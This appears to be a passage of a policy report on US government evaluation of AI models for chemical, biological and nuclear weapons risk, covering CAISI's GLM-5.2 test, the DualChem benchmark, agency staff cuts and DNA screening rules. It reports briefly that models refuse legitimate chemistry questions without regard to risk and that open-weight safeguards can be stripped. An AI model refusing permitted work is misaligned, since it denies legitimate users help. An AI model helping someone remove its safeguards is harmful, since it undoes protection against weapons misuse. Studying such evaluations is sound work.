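The Chinese model was far behind in hacking and programming but close in science. Its deficit on FrontierScience could easily be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, assuming the two scores are independent. High scores also leave little room for a gap. Still, the overall eight-month lag does not establish an eight-month lead in biological safety.

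The second assessment dealt more directly with biological misuse. It covered GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 and which the centre considered probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Evaluators put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and other models. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

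The biology test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a fluent wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The chance that a user gets useful help is

P(useful answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is correct, given that the model answers).

How often a model gives useful help with dangerous questions depends on how often it answers and how often its answers are correct. For example, a model that answers 80% of the questions and gets half of those answers right helps 40% of the time, while one that answers 20% and gets 90% of those right helps 18% of the time. If only a fifth of the first model's answers were correct, it would help 16% of the time, less often than the second. The centre measured how often GLM-5.2 answered dangerous questions. In its 2024 tests of Claude and o1, it had measured something like accuracy, on harmless questions.

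Even the first factor describes only the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI acknowledged that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, but it did not test a copy without them. An attacker with the skill to remove the safeguards would use such a copy, so the more important unknown is how accurate GLM-5.2 is when it no longer refuses. The assessment did not test knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons.

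The centre finished its work 22 days after GLM-5.2's release and published the results nine days later, on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). This was much quicker than a laboratory trial, but by then the model had been available to download for a month. The findings could warn the government about the Chinese model but came too late to make its release safer.

### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

DualChem, a test of dual-use chemistry, partly filled the gap in chemistry. The US centre developed it with the data company Scale AI, which published it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The two had announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

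Experts assembled DualChem's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale said earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ones that either a chemist with a legitimate purpose or an attacker might ask. Scale keeps the questions private.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They generally got about 50% of the answers right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of the top score is

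√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percentage points, so the gap between the best models and the typical one is too large to be luck.

Models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use. Answering may be reasonable, since most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question are presumably students or chemists. But Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, and they found no such pattern. If that is right, the models' refusals inconvenience legitimate users and are not concentrated on the questions where refusing would do the most good.

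Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. But FedScoop reported no scores for novices, with or without a model, or for working chemists. Without those comparisons, a score of 67% might be higher than most chemists would get, or lower than someone could get after an hour with a search engine.

The DualChem result also lacks a threat scenario. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that evaluators should specify the attacker and the bottleneck that a model removes. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax but made the nerve agent sarin, for which it had trained chemists and its own production plant. Help that would have been trivial to them might matter a great deal to someone working alone, and DualChem's average score does not distinguish between these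 two kinds of attacker.

Scale has a commercial interest in the result because it builds tests for governments and companies, and it told FedScoop that it could easily make more for other fields. DualChem is still useful, since it gives the government a private chemistry test to run on each new model. But the published figures are Scale's own, and the US centre has not yet published a DualChem score for any named model.

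### What more than 40 evaluations might contain

In May 2026 CAISI reported "more than 40" evaluations and said that some of the models remained unreleased. It did not define an evaluation. The exercise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered four subjects, so if the centre counts each subject separately, 40 evaluations could mean as few as ten models. If it counts each exercise once, the two reports from 2024 are apparently the only ones with published results from a dedicated biology test, about 5% of the total. The biology questions put to GLM-5.2 came after that statement. None of the published assessments includes a nuclear test.

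The centre has probably done more biology testing than this suggests. In November 2026 NIST still listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it should concentrate on, and companies would have little reason to supply models without safeguards unless the centre planned to ask them dangerous questions. But cyber-attacks are on the same list, and they are easier to test because the whole task takes place on a computer. The total does not show how the centre divides its effort.

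The centre has good reasons to withhold some of its findings. Exact questions and answers could help an attacker. Companies also take part voluntarily and may stop if the centre publishes embarrassing results about a product they have not yet announced. Neither reason requires the centre to withhold everything. In 2024 it published general biology findings without explaining how to make a weapon. SecureBio published similar findings in 2026, after a week's access to a pre-release model with its biological filters off. It reported that the model beat all its human experts on knowledge tests and did well on longer tasks, though those results were less conclusive.

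Private findings can still be useful if companies act on them. CAISI said the agreements were "driving voluntary product improvements", but it gave no example of a company that had changed a model or delayed a release because of a biology or nuclear test. A company might well have fixed a serious fault quietly, but outsiders could not tell that apart from a test that found nothing or was never run.

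### Companies' own thresholds

AI companies also judge the danger of their own models, and they publish more of their conclusions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on protections called AI Safety Level 3, partly to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company described this as a precaution. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons of those kinds.

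Broadly, a known weapon is one that somebody has already made or described, so a model can help by explaining the steps and correcting mistakes. A novel weapon requires original research, and Wain-Hobson's doubts about AI-designed viruses apply mainly to novel weapons. The Active Site trial is mainly relevant to known weapons, but it tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot show whether Anthropic was right about a model released more than a year later.

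A company has mixed motives when it rates its own model against a threshold, because the result determines which safeguards it thinks the model needs. A low rating saves money and spares customers needless refusals, while a high one can be good publicity. A second opinion from a government would therefore be valuable, even if it were only one sentence long.

No government body appears to have published an assessment of Anthropic's model. In November 2026, the newest model assessment on the US centre's page was of GLM-5.2, from July. The UK institute's trends report covers models released up to October 2025 and does not name the models behind its biology scores. Either body may have given Anthropic its view in private, but customers, legislators and rival companies have only Anthropic's own account to rely on.

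Confirmation would be most useful for the second half of Anthropic's judgement, which concerns novel weapons. If Anthropic was wrong about known weapons, it has given some biologists and chemists safeguards they did not need, but if it was wrong about novel ones, Opus 5.5 is on sale with weaker protection than Anthropic's own rules would require. Governments also know more than companies do about what state weapons programmes have tried, which would help them judge whether a model's suggestion was new.

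## The 2025 dismissals at the standards and nuclear agencies

On 19 February 2025 the US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, looked likely to lose most of its staff. Axios reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to cut 497 probationary employees, federal workers who are in roughly the first year of a post and are easier to dismiss. The same day Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the cuts would remove the government's "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

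NIST eventually dismissed 73 people, apparently none of them technical staff. NNSA had told about 300 employees that they were dismissed, then took nearly all of them back within days. Both agencies lost many more people in other ways.

### Green-Lowe's argument

In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Green-Lowe argued that cutting recent hires would remove most of the NIST experts who understood catastrophic risks. The government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, so most of these experts had recently come from the private sector. He said nobody else could take over, because the institute was "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". He did not object to dismissing probationary staff in other departments, but he asked for exceptions at NIST, where he thought the savings would be trivial.

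Most of the experts at the U.S. AI Safety Institute were recent hires. The institute was only 15 months old, and Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that most of its staff were still probationary. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had joined in 2024, as had four other senior staff named in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST does not appear to have published how many of the institute's staff knew any biology or chemistry, so the number of such experts at risk is unknown.

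Green-Lowe also described the plan correctly. The 497 posts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff who ran the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor factories and research. Managers had already told some employees that they would be dismissed. Yet officials had not decided how many people to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). It was unclear whether the administration was targeting the institute's work or the people who were easiest to fire. If it only wanted quick cuts, it had little reason to refuse a few exceptions.

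The weakest part of the argument was the claim that nobody else could do the work. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had made a similar claim two weeks earlier in a farewell post praising her colleagues. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that she said no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill or subject expertise. That is plausible for AI engineering but wrong for nuclear weapons, because NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for ten months and had the secret knowledge that the institute lacked.

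The claim was partly right for biology. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security had helped the institute test o1, and they would still have been available to write questions and judge answers. But the institute held the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its engineers knew how to set up the models. Without them, the government would have lost an established way to put the biologists' questions to unreleased models.

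### Who left NIST

In early March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number first reported. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and "No technical staff were included," according to Axios. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* also reports the count of 73. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

Neither outlet reported where the other 31 people worked, so some may have been at the institute. It is also unclear whether "technical" staff included biosecurity specialists who decide what to test, as well as the engineers who run the tests. Still, if Axios's sources were right, Green-Lowe's main fear did not come true. House Democrats had also written to the department to object, but no official has explained why the cuts shrank.

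On 13 March a federal judge in Maryland, James Bredar, ordered 18 agencies to temporarily reinstate the probationary staff they had dismissed. The government had claimed to be dismissing people for poor performance, but Bredar found that these were mass layoffs, which required advance notice to the states, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) listed NIST among the agencies covered.

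The Commerce Department reinstated its dismissed employees on 17 March but put them on paid administrative leave, so they did not return to work immediately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025). Reuters reporters Douglas and Volcovici wrote that the department cancelled the reinstatements at its weather and oceans agency after an appeals court sided with the administration on 9 April. The same department lawyer had handled the earlier letters, so NIST's staff probably received similar news, but no published report confirms it.

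Dismissals account for only a small part of NIST's losses. More than 700 people left the agency in 2025, according to APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026). Only about 80 of them used the government's deferred resignation scheme, which paid people for several months if they agreed to resign. Even if the total includes all 73 dismissals, more than 500 people left without being dismissed or using the scheme.

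Few departures from the institute itself are public. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly left on 5 February, two weeks before the cuts became news. Christina Knight, a senior policy adviser, went to Scale AI to work on red-teaming and safety evaluations, according to Stanford Law School's *Christina Q. Knight*. Scale later built the DualChem chemistry test with the US centre, so a government office can still draw on some of the experience of staff who leave. Christiano stayed and was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* noted that the centre "has experienced departures" but did not give a number.

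### The nuclear agency's reversal

The NNSA dismissals came first. On 27 January 2025, the agency received a list of about 300 probationary employees. Managers had 200 characters to explain why each person's job mattered, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025). They asked for exemptions, but the administration refused most of them. President Trump signed an order for large-scale staff reductions on 11 February, and the dismissals followed two days later (Flatoff, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*, 2025).

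Members of Congress from both parties complained to the energy secretary, Chris Wright. By late on Friday 14 February, about a day after the first notices, NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, had rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals (Associated Press, *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers*, 2025). Telling the workers took longer because the department had already shut off their email and phones, and managers spent a holiday weekend looking for their personal contact details (Nilsen and Marsh, *Trump officials struggled to reinstate nuclear weapons staff after firing hundreds*). On 25 February Robbins said all the reinstated workers had returned (Salem, *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*, 2025).

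Published counts of the dismissals range from fewer than 50 to 350. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) counted 177 termination notices, of which it had rescinded 150 and kept 27. News outlets reported 300 or more dismissals. NPR found that some people whose managers told them they were fired never received a letter, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The Energy Department's figure of "less than 50" is accurate only for the people who stayed dismissed.

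Those who briefly lost their jobs included staff who oversaw warhead assembly at the Pantex plant in Texas and others who worked to keep plutonium and enriched uranium away from terrorists. Many held a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets. The final 27 were mostly in less specialised posts, including ten programme analysts, two public affairs staff, two engineers, and some accountants and personnel staff. The department called such roles "primarily administrative and clerical", which is broadly fair, though job titles can be misleading. One person who stayed dismissed was a biochemist and engineer who led the team enforcing safety standards at a warhead plant, according to The New York Times' *DOGE cuts reach key nuclear scientists, bomb engineers and safety experts*.

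None of the 27 posts was in a counterterrorism or non-proliferation office, the kind that most likely handled NNSA's work on Claude. The agency did not list the 150 people it called back, so they could have included an AI tester who was out of work for a day. Some of the testers may have been laboratory employees, who work for contractors and whom the department said it had exempted from the dismissals. No published account identifies an AI tester among those dismissed, and the Claude project continued at least until August 2025, when Anthropic announced its classifier.

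The NNSA lost more expertise through buyouts than through dismissals. More than 130 employees accepted the deferred resignation offer, about five times the number whose dismissals were not reversed. Those who took the offer included at least 27 engineers, five physicists or other scientists and a well-known arms control expert. Together, the two groups made up about 8% of the agency's federal staff of 2,000.

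NNSA had little control over which experts took the offer, because it could not refuse an individual's request to leave. It could only exempt whole job categories on grounds of national security or public safety. It had exempted 503 posts this way, including drivers who transport nuclear materials, naval reactor engineers and seven leaders of its nuclear emergency teams. The few people who know both weapons physics and chatbots would be easy to overlook under this system, because they do not form a recognised category.

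### How cuts weaken a specialist team

Neither agency has published an account of how the cuts affected its AI testing. Most of the evidence on how cuts harm specialist work comes from weapons maintenance, encryption and nuclear clean-up, so some of what follows about AI evaluators is inference.

The loss of know-how is well documented in weapons work. In the early 2000s, NNSA staff no longer knew how to make a classified material for an old warhead, and the programme ran late and $69 million over budget, according to USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025). Becoming a fully qualified weapons engineer can take ten years, even with an advanced degree. The 2025 buyouts came so suddenly that some departing staff had no time to prepare their successors, and one senior official asked The New York Times who would teach the new people.

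An AI testing team would probably lose less, because its software and question sets stay behind. But a newcomer might not know that a low score came from a badly designed tool, or that two experts had argued for a week over one of the answers.

Staff who need security clearances take longer to replace. In *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes this delay at the government's cybersecurity agency, which was rebuilding after its own cuts in 2025. Testing AI for nuclear risks would very likely face the same delay, while the US centre's unclassified work is less exposed to it.

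The danger of having only one person per field is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a team of 20 has a single expert in each of four fields, and five people leave at random. The chance that all four experts stay is

C(16,5) / C(20,5) = 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 0.28,

so there is a 72% chance that the team loses its only expert in at least one field. With two experts in each field, the chance that some field loses both is only about 20%. Dismissals by start date can be worse than random ones if a team hired its engineers first and its biologists last.

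The Energy Department's clean-up office, which is separate from NNSA, lost four of 11 specialists who prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions, according to an employee quoted by Halper and Natanson in *How DOGE detonated a crisis at a highly sensitive nuclear weapons agency*. Neither the US centre nor NNSA has disclosed how many biologists or weapons scientists it has for AI work, so it is only a guess that they depend on single experts, though a reasonable one for an office as small as the US centre.

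Rehiring was slow across the government. The administration froze hiring in January 2025, and new employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce that year at any of the science agencies APS News reviewed. NNSA could not hire that year's graduates of its own fellowship programme. By December, the US centre was advertising for biosecurity experts and biologists, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It offered several ways to join, including guest research posts, which suggests it had found some room to recruit despite the freeze.

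The dismissals may also make people less willing to apply. An NNSA employee told NPR that nuclear security is hard and not especially well paid, so "why would anybody want to take these jobs?" Job security had been one of the few advantages the government could offer over private employers. But NNSA had trouble recruiting long before 2025, and nobody has published application numbers from before and after the dismissals. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) predicted that AI experts would also have second thoughts about applying. In July 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, blamed private-sector salaries for the difficulty of recruiting model testers, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Pay and job security could both matter, since a worker who gives up a high salary for public service has more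 reason to care whether the job will last.

Staff cuts might also make AI companies trust an evaluator less. A company that shares an unreleased model with its safeguards off relies on people it knows to protect the model and understand the results, and it may become more cautious if those people leave. This is entirely inference, and events so far count against it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the US centre after 2025, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026.

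### The administration's case

The administration defended the cuts as part of a general effort to shrink the government. NNSA told Markey that the cuts were meant to "enhance accountability and reduce waste", not to reach a particular number of staff. It said it had considered whether cutting each probationary post would immediately affect national security or public safety, and that the risks were "manageable". It also warned that further reductions could affect its work more widely.

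Trump said he was not concerned about the nuclear dismissals, and described the approach as firing people and then putting some of them back. That can be reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse, and the corrections at NNSA did come quickly, but it relies on someone noticing the mistake. Members of Congress know what a warhead plant does, and some have one in their state, but few would have noticed the loss of a biologist who tested chatbots.

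NNSA's claim to have considered each post is much more plausible for the final 27 dismissals than for the first round, because a careful review would not normally lead an agency to withdraw 85% of its notices. Wright later conceded, "I probably moved a little too quickly there." Considering only "immediate" effects on national security was also a low standard. Losing a trainee has almost no immediate effect, but the agency may badly need her in five years, when she would have been qualified.

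The administration's argument about the AI institute concerned policy as well as size. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Someone with this view might welcome the loss of cautious staff because companies could then move faster. Frazier replied that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set, so losing its experts would make any AI policy harder to carry out, including Trump's.

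Lutnick seems to have agreed at least in part. He praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, and in his June statement he kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's subjects. The administration then gave the centre 17 tasks in its AI Action Plan. It changed the centre's name and its rhetoric but kept the tests, which suggests that the dismissals planned in February 2025 were not a considered decision to stop assessing weapons risks.

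### What the centre's later work says about lost capacity

The departures of 2025 did not stop the centre from testing models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and Transformer reported two months later that it still had some of the best technical staff in Washington.

The total is a poor measure of how much it lost, because it includes evaluations from before the cuts and cannot show what a fuller team would have done. NIST's encryption testers, for example, cut their backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. Their laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. In CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), their programme manager, David Hawes, said they had reduced the backlog "in spite of the loss" of colleagues and would otherwise have been well ahead.

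The shortage of recent public reports is also weak evidence of decline. White House officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments but continue testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Under that instruction, the centre would have published just as little even if it had plenty of biologists.

Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models credited the UK institute with finding several weaknesses and the US centre with none. The 2025 departures are one possible explanation, but the US centre may have reported weaknesses privately, and the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. To tell whether the departures weakened the US centre's biology work, outsiders would need to know how many biologists it employed in January 2025, how many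 of them stayed, and how long it took to replace the rest.

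## The loss of biosecurity staff at the White House

The 2025 dismissals apparently spared the US centre's technical staff, but the White House seems to have lost most of the people who would have decided how to respond to the centre's biology findings. The Washington Post reported the losses in August 2026, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. According to former officials, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of President Biden's term. At times under President Trump, it had nobody who worked only on biosecurity.

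During this period the White House was supposed to be rewriting the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can stop an attacker even if a chatbot has helped them. The new rules were due in August 2025 but did not come out until 5 November 2026.

### The former officials' account

The figure of 30 comes from three former officials, who spoke anonymously to avoid professional retaliation. Two had worked on biosecurity for both Trump and Biden, and the third only for Biden. A fourth, who also served both, agreed that the team shrank quickly after Trump returned. Three former officials also told the Post that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

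They said the White House had relied instead on a small, changing group of people. One was a junior fellow without a security clearance, and another worked part-time for RAND. Two came from the CIA and knew little about biosecurity, and one was an Air Force doctor who had previously advised the White House's medical staff. The fellow's lack of clearance would have been a serious handicap, because much of what the government knows about groups seeking biological weapons is classified.

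The drop was probably smaller than from 30 to zero, because 30 was the former officials' upper figure and "nobody dedicated solely to biosecurity" doesn't count people who worked on it part-time. The former officials may also think highly of a team whose work they shared. But the White House did not address the Post's questions about staffing, and it could easily have rebutted the story if the team were still large.

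The account of the closure of the National Security Council's health security unit also comes from unnamed sources, two of the former officials. Without citing them, the Post reported that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Wider reorganisations also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. Homeland Security specialists had helped the US centre test o1 on biology, so the centre may have lost a partner. Those specialists may, however, have worked elsewhere in the department.

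Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

Spending fell much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year. The administration had proposed further cuts, and the council concluded that the administration's latest budget request did not match its rhetoric on biosecurity. The Post's summary gave no dollar amounts. The total is hard to calculate because no one agency is responsible for biosecurity, and the council complained that reorganisations were "clouding budgetary transparency".

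A team of 30 would be a very small part of such a total. At an assumed $250,000 per person, it would cost $7.5 million a year, about as much as four trials like Active Site's.

### From a test result to a decision

The US centre found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did. The US government could not make the model safer, but it could have tightened controls on DNA orders, told intelligence agencies what to watch for, or bought more vaccines. These options involve different departments, and a model tester has no authority over any of them. The White House team's job was to coordinate the departments and give senior officials scientific advice.

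Giving that advice includes judging whether a laboratory result matters to a real attacker. In August 2026, *Science* published the work on AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. The Post called the work a clear sign of what was becoming possible, while the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson doubts that the method will soon work for human diseases. An official who has read both opinions needs someone who can explain the virology and knows whether any group is trying to do this.

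Policy staff can also decide in advance which results should lead to action. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that the government needs "clear triggers for action before a crisis". Under a hypothetical rule, if a quarter of novices with AI could complete Active Site's core tasks, the government would have to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders within 60 days. A tester could measure the success rate, but only senior officials could commit the government to the response.

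The government did receive warnings. In summer 2025, OpenAI's researchers determined that its models were close to what the company calls "high" capability in biology. OpenAI briefed the administration and invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting in July. The new DNA rules were due in August.

### How DNA screening works

Biologists often order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the usual check from a supplier's point of view. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

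This check works whichever chatbot the customer used, even if its safeguards failed, because a chatbot cannot supply the material for the procedures it explains. Active Site gave its participants everything they needed, so the nine who completed the core tasks never had to get an order approved by a supplier. If AI doubled an attacker's chance of completing the laboratory work, while screening halved the chance of getting the DNA, the overall chance of success would stay the same.

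Screening is much weaker when it is voluntary. Suppose that four suppliers in five screen their orders, and that those four stop 90% of dangerous ones. A buyer who picks a supplier at random gets the DNA with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

If the fifth supplier screened as well, the probability would fall to 10%. But a buyer who looks for the supplier that doesn't screen will succeed every time. That supplier also saves money, and Gammack warns that it may win orders away from companies that do screen.

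Matching orders against a list is also limited because AI tools may eventually design dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts only 63 agents and toxins on the main US list, or about 150 when export controls are included. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that they had patched gaps that let AI-designed versions of toxins past existing screening systems. Screening software therefore needs regular updates and tests.

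### Eighteen months without a replacement

American nucleic acid screening began as a private effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s.

The Biden administration used conditions on research funding to make screening harder to avoid. Under April 2024 rules described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that met certain requirements. The suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace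 the framework.

The order left suppliers in an awkward position. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" the old framework. But on 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still described a federal standard, one that would become stricter on 13 October. Companies would then have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they do, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

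Pressure for firmer rules had grown in the meantime. In June 2026, scientists, security experts, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed an open letter, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The new policy is stronger than the old one in several respects, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explain. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's laboratory.

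| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the suppliers themselves | NIST, which tests the screening services |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that no verified service has authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |
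| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | The same |

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government is phasing in the requirements, which will apply in full from October 2027, more than two years after the original deadline.

The policy's main gap is the same as its predecessor's. Privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from any supplier. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them. An American law would still not stop foreign suppliers from selling to customers outside the United States, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk.

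Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in the move from voluntary screening to verification. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder but thought that some wording was vague and that the length threshold left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines and that people can alter pathogens without ordering a whole sequence.

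NIST must now write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and red-team the screening services, but only "subject to the availability of funding". The agency had already lost many of its staff in 2025, and CSIS reported that the administration had proposed cutting its budget. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes NIST's existing programme on the subject, but Endy still worried that the agency had a lot to do in a short time with no certainty of funding.

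It is unclear whether the delay did any harm. Many large suppliers already screened their orders voluntarily. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told the Post that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that the country had time to prepare. The poor results of Active Site's novices in 2025 are consistent with that view, but the government lost 15 months of the time it had to prepare.

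### The rebuilding of 2026

The administration became more interested in AI risks in spring 2026, when new models proved good at hacking. In July it published a policy on dangerous biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlighted the part on AI. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* reports that, under the policy, the White House science office will set up an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

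That summer OpenAI also held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to an unnamed person familiar with them. The Post cited a Politico report of a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led the first Trump administration's coronavirus vaccine programme was working on AI tools to speed up biological defences.

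These efforts do not necessarily mean that the White House has a new team. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update national strategies. The new screening rules followed in November, but the White House does not appear to have disclosed how many biosecurity specialists it now employs.

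### Staffing or political choice

A White House official told the Post that the Biden-era screening policy was inadequate and technically limited, despite the many staff who had worked on it. The official said the administration had been developing policy "for over a year", including in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The November rules support part of this reply, because verification by NIST is better than asking suppliers to vouch for themselves. But the White House could have told suppliers to follow the old framework until the new one was ready.

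The shortage of staff probably slowed work on the new policy. It gives tasks to NIST and the health and agriculture departments, and staff had to get them to agree on technical details. Biden's much larger team published its framework six months after his October 2023 order on AI, while Trump's team took 18 months after his May 2025 order to publish a replacement. The comparison is a little unfair to Trump's staff because their policy is more ambitious.

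A better comparison is the July policy on dangerous research, which came from the same May 2025 order. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make pathogens more harmful. This was a much higher political priority because the administration believes that such research in China caused the coronavirus pandemic. Yet Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* dates the policy to 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order and only three and a half months before the screening rules. If political interest alone had determined the timing, the July policy should have arrived much sooner.

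But the staff shortage was largely the result of political choices. The administration cut the team and focused in 2025 on removing barriers to AI development, and ChinaTalk says biosecurity "largely fell off their radar". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a rare convergence of bipartisan and industry support for screening, so opposition is a poor explanation for the delay. The rules appeared within months of the White House taking a renewed interest, with no public sign that the team had grown back to close to 30 people. A draft may have been nearly finished by then, but the timing suggests that attention from senior officials mattered at least as much as the number of specialists.

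## The US centre in 2026: money, leadership and publication

The White House's biosecurity team shrank because people left, but the US centre kept a strong technical staff and went on testing models in 2026. However, it had three heads between April and July, White House officials told it to stop publishing, and it had little say when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models. Each of these problems can weaken an evaluator even if no tester leaves.

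### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked for Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. Having him judge his former employer's products was also a fair concern, but officials could have raised it before he started. The episode suggests that the Commerce Department and the White House had hardly discussed the appointment.

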